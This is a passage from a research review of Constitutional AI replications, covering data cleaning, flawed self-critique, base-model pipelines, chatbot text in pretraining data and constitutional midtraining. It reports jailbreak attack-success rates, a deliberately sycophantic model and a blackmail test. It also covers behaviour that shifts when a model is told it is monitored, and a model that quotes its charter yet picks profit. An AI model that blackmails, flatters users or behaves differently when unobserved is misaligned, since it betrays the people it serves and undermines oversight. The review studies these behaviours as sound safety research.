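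The evidence doesn't show whether cleaning the data prevents the loops. All these figures describe predictions on cleaned training text, whereas the loops appeared when the first model wrote long answers of its own. The follow-up even notes that its curves match the healthy part of the curves from the run that collapsed. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition but did not run them, and there was no matching run on uncleaned data. The project does show that the pipeline trains stably on cleaned data.

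Other people could hardly have settled the question from the released files. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed the final model at 266,000 parameters instead of 8 billion. Llama 3 8B has 65 normalisation layers with 4,096 weights each, or 266,240 in total, so the upload probably contained those layers and almost nothing else.

Cleaning both responses in a pair has a drawback too. A looping response would be useful as the rejected response, since DPO could use it to train the model to avoid loops, but cleaning removes the loop from the pair.

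A strict pipeline can't use GPT-4o-mini, but finding repetition doesn't require a language model. One of the follow-up's unused tests computes

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word phrases}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word phrases}}$$

If an answer consists of "have a great day" three times in a row, only four of its 11 two-word phrases are distinct, so its rep-2 is 0.64. A developer could drop every revision whose rep-2 is above some threshold.

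Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a more general filter of this kind in a controlled experiment. It estimates how much new information each word of a text brings:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word $i$ that has not occurred earlier in the text. In "have a great day have a great evening", the first four words are new, so each has a $\Lambda$ of 1. At the second "have", the shortest new phrase is "have a great evening", so $\Lambda$ is 4. The last three words have values of 3, 2 and 1. The sum is 14, and $\hat{H}$ is 24/14, or 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits per word.

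Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own documents for six rounds. Each round produced 80 documents and used 40 for training. Choosing the 40 with the highest $\hat{H}$, instead of 40 at random, left the final model with 19% less repetition and 42% more distinct three-word phrases. A filter based on the model's own probabilities had no significant effect on either. With the $\hat{H}$ filter, the text still became more repetitive over the rounds, but more slowly. That filter also selects for much the same property as the tests measure, so the result provides little evidence about the documents' quality.

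Filtering has failed in harsher conditions. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained small code models repeatedly on their own programs and tested four filters, including ones based on whether the code compiled and how highly the model rated it. No filter prevented collapse in every model family, and by the fifth round, scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder test, were close to zero with every filter. Constitutional AI normally trains on a model's own text only twice, so errors have fewer rounds to compound.

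### Critics that miss faults and invent them

A repetition filter doesn't measure whether a revision is better than the original. A revision's quality depends on the critique, and Bai and colleagues found that even their 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They used versions whose refusals other developers had suppressed by removing one direction from the models' internal activations, because the effect of the critique would otherwise have been hard to separate from that of existing safety training. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

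Most of the models cut the share of harmful answers by more than half. A version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 did best. Qwen2.5 7B improved little because it often failed to identify the harm, and some of its revisions made the answers more harmful. Removing its refusals may have damaged its ability to recognise harm. In other failures, a model added a warning but left the dangerous content in place. Models often defended their answers to cybercrime requests as educational.

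Critics also made the opposite error of finding harm in harmless answers. The standard critique instruction from 2022 asks the model to identify what is harmful, which presupposes that the answer contains something harmful. Chacón Menke and Phan reduced this error by telling the critic to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".

*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a blog report, gives figures for such false alarms. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they wanted to hear, and then had it criticise and revise 50 of its own answers. Half of the prompts contained a factual claim, such as that the flesh of a lychee is pink. On these prompts, self-revision improved four answers and made none worse.

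The other 25 prompts asked for feedback on a piece of writing or a solution to a mathematics problem. The model flagged 15 of its answers as sycophantic, but a 72B judge found only three sycophantic answers, so at least 12 of the flags were false alarms by the judge's standard. Revision improved none of the answers and made two worse. The author suggests that the model could check a claim about lychees against what it knew but had no similar way to check its opinion of a poem.

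These are small samples from a deliberately distorted model, and the judge can be wrong too. But they show a risk in labelling every revision as better than its original, as two of the pipelines in the table do. If the critic invents a fault and the revision tries to fix it, training on that pair can teach the wrong preference.

### The replication from a raw base model

Some projects inspired by Thinking Machines' call for a base-model replication did not start with a base model. In *open character training*, the preferred responses came from GLM-4.5-Air, a stronger assistant, with the constitution in its prompt, and the rejected responses came from Llama 3.1 8B without the constitution. A preference model can separate the two sets by recognising which model wrote each response, regardless of what is in the constitution.

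*Constitutional AI from Base Models* kept to the brief more closely. It put Llama-3.2-3B through three phases:

1. **Warm start.** 500 steps of SFT on six helpful responses written by a person.
2. **Revisions.** Answers to 42 prompts, each with four rounds of critique and revision under a constitution of 18 principles.
3. **Preference training.** 500 steps of DPO, with the revision as the winner and the original as the loser.

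The experimenter ran this with ten random seeds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the results on 24 jailbreak prompts and ten ordinary requests:

| Measure | After the warm start | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 88.75% | 87.92% |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.94 | 4.90 |

DPO reduced the number of successful attacks from 213 to 211 out of 240 (24 prompts with ten seeds each). The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the test can rule out a large improvement on these prompts, but it could easily have missed one of 5 points.

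The helpfulness test is weaker still. A 3B model that has seen six demonstrations should not score 4.94 out of 5, so the requests were probably easy or the judge lenient. The score had almost no room to rise, and its drop of 0.04 amounts to four points in total over 100 answers. A test with ten easy requests can detect a model that has stopped working, but not a modest loss of helpfulness like the one Zhang measured.

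The number of training steps also matters. 500 steps make at least 12 passes through the 42 pairs and at least 83 through the six demonstrations. The model could memorise both sets, which would explain why it learned to separate winners from losers in training but its behaviour on new prompts barely changed.

The DPO loss on a pair falls as the model's preference for the winner grows, so the report is wrong to describe a rising loss during DPO as expected. The average loss can rise if the model gets a few pairs badly wrong, or the graph may show losses from two different phases joined together.

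The project's main lesson is that "SFT does the heavy lifting" and DPO needs more data. The claim about SFT may be true of helpfulness. But SFT did not make the model safe, since nearly 89% of attacks still succeeded afterward, and the results include no score for the untouched base model to compare against. DPO probably does need more data, but the final experiment used only one amount. Bad revisions would have produced the same result, and adding more of them would not have helped. A person could have checked the quality of the revisions by reading all 42 pairs in an afternoon.

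Revisions can work well as preference data when there are more of them and a better model writes them. After the failed attempt at self-criticism, the author of *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* had a 72B model revise the sycophantic model's answers, which gave 2,683 pairs. Lower scores mean less sycophancy:

| Training | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic model, no repair | 0.447 |
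| SFT on the revisions | 0.348 |
| DPO, revision over original | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B before it was made sycophantic | 0.256 |

DPO used the same revisions as SFT and did far better, presumably because it also trained on the answers to avoid. The comparison is not quite even, since SFT ran for 40 steps and DPO for 160. The revisions were longer than the originals, with a median of 432 characters against 368, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

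### The 50% gain and the 161,000 pairs

An earlier run of the base-model replication looked much better. It improved attack success by an average of 50.3% across eight seeds, though individual seeds ranged from 4% to 71%. The experimenter had not yet fixed all the bugs, and the report does not say which ones affected that run, so it is best to disregard the figure.

The report also compares its 42 pairs with about 161,000 in Anthropic's original work, but Bai and colleagues actually used 182,831 comparisons labelled by a model, as well as human comparisons for helpfulness. The lower figure probably comes from Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, which is a different dataset. In *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-DPO-HH*, jackf857 obtained 159,384 usable pairs from that collection's training portion.

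Zhang found that Llama 3 8B collapsed. The report makes a smaller error in crediting this finding to Huang and colleagues, who wrote Hugging Face's recipe.

### Does the method make a model's style less flexible?

One reason to start from a base model is that it might keep a wider range of styles than an instruction-tuned model. *Constitutional AI from Base Models* tests this and reports that its model scored 2.28 out of 5 for style adherence, while an instruction-tuned model scored 5.0. It concludes that Constitutional AI reduces flexibility and that more data would probably not change this.

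The scores don't justify either claim. Style adherence measures whether a model writes in the style the user requests, which is a form of instruction following. An instruction-tuned model has been trained extensively to do this, while the other model had seen six demonstrations. Without scores for the base model and for the model after SFT, we can't tell whether the constitutional training lowered style adherence. A fair test would compare all three stages and also measure how much a model's answers vary when the user requests no style, which is closer to the original hypothesis.

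The constitution can change a model's style. Hugging Face rewrote two of Anthropic's principles to make the revisions sarcastic or humorous, in imitation of the chatbot Grok. The trained model turned down harmful requests with jokes. After DPO it used both the joking and the ordinary style, but the developers found it too snarky and recommended the version trained only with SFT. An instruction-tuned model wrote the jokes, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could do the same.

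### Engineering faults and costs

About half of the compute for the base-model replication went on debugging. Three faults account for much of the trouble:

- **Test prompts.** To replace the blunt requests that the model had refused from the start, the experimenter added the 24 jailbreaks, which used role-play, hypothetical scenarios or inserted instructions.
- **Judge output.** The judge returned formatting tokens instead of grades because the code sent it plain text. As an instruction-tuned model, it expected a chat template, the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation.
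- **Lost checkpoints.** The training service did not keep the models' weights permanently, so the experimenter had to add a step that exported them for later comparison.

Base models can have the opposite problem with chat markers, so a pipeline that uses a base model to write and an instruction-tuned model to grade needs both formats. Hugging Face had a milder formatting problem. Its revisions often began with a phrase such as "sure, here is a revised response", which the trained model would have learned to copy. Worked examples in the prompt made these openings less common.

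Small experiments of this kind are cheap. At $0.18 per million tokens, one seed cost $2 to $3 and all ten about $25. The report gives these estimates for larger runs:

| Preference pairs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 42 | About $24 |
| 1,000 | $50–60 |
| 10,000 | $500–600 |
| 161,000 | More than $8,000 |

At the last rate, the correct figure of 182,831 pairs would cost about $9,100. The price in the first row covers ten seeds. If the other prices do too, a single run with 1,000 pairs would cost $5 or $6. A developer could train on 42, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs to see whether more data helps, and pay people to check a sample of the revisions, for less than the price of the largest run.

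## Whether today's base models are still free of assistant text

*Constitutional AI from Base Models* first used test prompts so blunt that Llama-3.2-3B refused them before any safety training. Meta released that model in 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT, when the web already contained many examples of chatbots declining requests. If a base model has learned the assistant's role in pretraining, some of the final model's good behaviour comes from pretraining rather than from the constitution. This can happen even in a strict pipeline, because its rules cover only what happens after pretraining.

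### How assistant text gets in

Some assistant text gets into pretraining data by accident. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which documents a 15-trillion-token collection of web text, counted seven phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive crawls from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their frequency was roughly constant until the 2023-14 crawl, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The counts show that chatbot text became more common, but not how much of it there is, because people also write "delve" and plenty of chatbot text contains none of the seven phrases.

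Developers also add assistant text on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers scored web pages up to the end of 2024 with a quality classifier, whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. Pages that read like a chatbot's answer probably scored well, so the repetition may have multiplied whatever chatbot text the crawls contained.

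Olmo 3's midtraining data includes assistant text by design. Of the 100 billion tokens in that stage, about 6.1 billion are instruction data and 8.3 billion are reasoning traces, many of them written by models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The instruction data includes 1.45 million documents from the SFT set of Tülu 3. LIMA turned a base model into an assistant with 1,000 demonstrations. A warm start of that size would add very little to the assistant text that the Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on.

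Developers have a good commercial reason to include instruction data and reasoning traces in the training mix. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, the model trained with them averaged 50.7 on the developers' benchmarks for base models, compared with 48.8 for the model trained without them. In mathematics, the scores were 48.7 and 43.1.

In Olmo 3's training data, the developers separated chat turns with blank lines instead of special markers. When they included the markers, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answer. Someone who tests Olmo 3 by looking for chat markers in its output may therefore find none and wrongly conclude that it was never trained on chats.

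Olmo 3's predecessor was also trained with instruction data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its midtraining pool held 17 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. Training on Flan teaches a model to answer but does little to make it sound like a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues used the first OLMo as a control because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data, and its successors can't serve as that control because theirs did.

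Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. The company therefore released TrueBase, an extra checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter model from before any such data was added. TrueBase had trained on 10 trillion of the eventual 17 trillion tokens. It is probably among the best large models for a strict pipeline, but it may have trained on some model-written text. Arcee's supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full dataset, largely by having models rephrase existing text. If all of these were used, at least 1 trillion must have been in TrueBase's first 10 trillion, because only 7 trillion tokens came after it.

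### Answering a bare question

A model trained only on ordinary text should often continue a question with more questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this as a test in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with no examples, labels or instructions. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as either an attempt to answer, regardless of quality, or a continuation of the text.

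The three Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues tested answered every time. Llama 3.1 8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came in a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. This helps the case for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model.

The mathematics-focused Qwen models were also at their best with the bare question. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

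| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

This is the opposite of GPT-3, which needed a few-shot prompt to work as an assistant at all. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers. According to Qwen's documentation, the pretraining data for the mathematics models included chat-style question-and-answer pairs, which makes this likely, but the exact format is a guess. Textbooks also print solutions after problems, so a model could learn to answer mathematics questions without training on any assistant text. The test would be more informative with requests that rarely come with a printed answer, such as asking for advice about a rude neighbour.

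The table also shows that a poor starting prompt can make training look more effective than it is. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the 1.5B model to about 40% under all three templates. This was a gain of 32 points with the R1-Zero template but only 7 with the bare question. Much of the training with the R1-Zero template went into undoing the damage the template had done.

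### Refusals and borrowed names

Refusals look like stronger evidence of assistant text, because few people on the web turn down requests in a chatbot's words. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

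Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half the time. One of the researchers added in the comments below the post that Pythia 12B, also an older model, refused 13% of requests, and refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. So a base model can refuse without training on any chatbot transcripts. One commenter suggested that the word "assistant" is enough to prompt refusals, since a model would predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples.

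How the models refused is more informative than how often. The newer models often refused in much the same way as their chat versions, while LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals or replied that it did not understand the request. Kissane and colleagues also found a direction associated with refusal by comparing the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the base versions of Qwen and Gemma from refusing, as it does with chat models, but did not work on LLaMA 1. These results are consistent with the newer models having learned refusal from chatbots, but they could also have other explanations, since LLaMA 1 is a weaker model and Gemma's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data.

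Another popular test is to ask a model who it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models named themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude. The results do not separate base models from chat models, and a chat model may have picked up the wrong name in post-training. In *Trained with chatgpt outputs*, a discussion of the chatbot Zephyr, a Hugging Face developer attributed its ChatGPT-like answers to the base model, because the fine-tuning data had been filtered to remove such answers. This is only an anecdote, and the filter may have missed some of them.

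A base model can identify itself as ChatGPT without having trained on ChatGPT's answers. Thousands of news articles mention the name, and it is a plausible continuation of "I am an AI assistant called". The answer still shows that the model associates the word "assistant" with a particular modern chatbot.

### How to check a given model

No single test settles the matter, but a developer can learn a good deal in a day or two:

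1. Read the data documentation. The useful facts are the date of the latest web text, the contents of midtraining, the examples behind any quality filter, and the amount of synthetic text.
2. Give the model a few hundred varied requests with no template, and count how many it answers. Run the same requests on an older model such as Pythia for comparison.
3. Add plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", then try harmful requests and questions about the model's name. Read the refusals instead of only counting them, and repeat the test with a label other than "Assistant:".
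4. Run the whole pipeline a second time with a different constitution, keeping the prompts, examples and number of training steps the same.

The last check takes the most resources and is the most useful, because it measures the constitution's effect regardless of what was in the base model's pretraining data. Suppose that 90% of attacks succeed against the base model, and 50% after training with the constitution. If 60% succeed after the same training with a constitution about punctuation, the content of the real one accounts for only 10 points of the 40-point drop. The other 30 come from the worked examples, the training itself and what the base model already associated with being an assistant.

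Thinking Machines asked for a comparison with and without instruction-tuned models. With a base model like Olmo 3, that would compare a lot of assistant data with somewhat less of it. A small difference in results could mean that instruction-tuned models matter little, or that the base model had already learned most of what they would have contributed.

### An assistant from before 1931

One way to be sure that a base model has read no chatbot transcripts is to train it on old books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter model and 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and case law. They then made it conversational in three stages:

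1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works into pairs of requests and responses, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, and trained talkie with online DPO, in which the preference pairs come from the model's own fresh responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.
3. They fine-tuned the model again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

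The first stage is a warm start that needed no modern demonstrations, because a cookbook already has the form of a request and an answer. The other two stages rely on a modern assistant. During the second stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of quality because the same judge supplied the training labels.

Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7B version wrote in "listicles" after this training, and they accept that AI feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic. The judge only chose between texts that talkie had produced, but that was enough to move a model trained on Edwardian prose towards the bulleted style of a chatbot. A judge's preferences can therefore shape a model even when the base model writes all the training data. This is a good reason to count outside labels as well as outside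 text when deciding whether a pipeline is strict.

Later text also leaked into the pretraining data. The 7B version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13B version has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This information probably came from documents with wrong dates or from modern introductions to old books. Such leaks matter a lot for experiments in predicting the future, but much less here, since a preface from 1950 contains no assistant text.

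The researchers hope eventually to use their old-text base models as judges, which would remove the modern influence from that step. This looks premature at 13 billion parameters, because base models of about that size have judged poorly even with modern training data, and talkie's training text is worse. In the researchers' experiments, training on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. The larger model they were planning might do better.

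If talkie were the judge, its judgments would also reflect the values of 1930. Kundu and colleagues warned that how a model interprets a general principle such as "what is best for humanity" depends on its pretraining data, and talkie would be an extreme test of this.

The talkie team also released a modern twin with the same architecture and training compute, but trained on FineWeb. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin is meant for controlled comparisons. Running the same constitutional pipeline on both models would be interesting, but it could not isolate the effect of assistant text, because their training data is nearly a century apart and differs in many other ways. A twin trained on web pages from before November 2022 would be a better control.

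### A constitution in midtraining

The opposite approach is to deliberately train the base model on the desired text. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a large and varied set of documents about them. They mixed these evenly with ordinary high-quality text and continued training the base version of Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on the mixture. They trained a control model on only the ordinary text.

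The corpus's 394 million tokens include two versions of the same documents, one with passages of explicit reasoning (258 million) and one without (137 million). The researchers trained four constitutional models, which differed in whether the documents contained the reasoning and whether the values came in a planned order. Neither choice made much lasting difference.

Every model was tested at three points: straight after midtraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which did nothing to reinforce the models' values. One test gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. On average, the constitutional models' blackmail rate was lower than the control's by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points at the three stages. SFT made all the models, including the control, more prone to blackmail, but the gap barely changed. At every stage, the constitutional models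 also gave better answers to new questions about AI safety and did no worse on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Other gains disappeared after SFT. Straight after midtraining, the constitutional models did better than the control when a user pushed back over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when the prompt said whether anyone was monitoring them. Cho and colleagues suggest that midtraining instils default behaviour more firmly than the ability to resist pressure.

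No model in the experiment received the same constitutional content during SFT, so the results show that the content helped, but not that midtraining was the right place for it. The SFT was also small by industrial standards, and the researchers did not follow it with DPO. A version of Claude wrote the whole corpus, so the design does not separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of Claude's interpretation of it.

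The main lesson for anyone starting from a released base model is that only a few hundred million tokens of text about values were enough to affect behaviour. Olmo 3's midtraining has more than 20 times as many tokens of instruction data as the longer version of this corpus. The two kinds of text are quite different, but it would be surprising if billions of tokens of instructions and answers had no effect on behaviour.

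Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such traces can be easy to overwrite. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, but only 13% of the time if 164 of the fine-tuning examples had favoured profit. In conversation, both versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally.

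The same probably holds for assistant text that a base model absorbed by accident. A small amount of a pipeline's training data may be enough to override what the model learned from chatbots if the data clearly contradicts it, but when the data is ambiguous, the model falls back on its old habits. A constitution that prescribes polite, harmless answers mostly matches those habits, so it is a poor test of what a constitution can do. A better test would be a constitution that prescribes something chatbots rarely do, such as answering in a single blunt sentence.

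Models also only partly followed midtrained rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed models obeying those two clauses with ones that only described such obedience. No amount of midtraining they tried changed the behaviour of Gemma 3 4B, which is closer in size to the models in most replications.

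Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. With Gemma 4 26B, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In the runs with written reasoning, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still made the profit-maximising choice.
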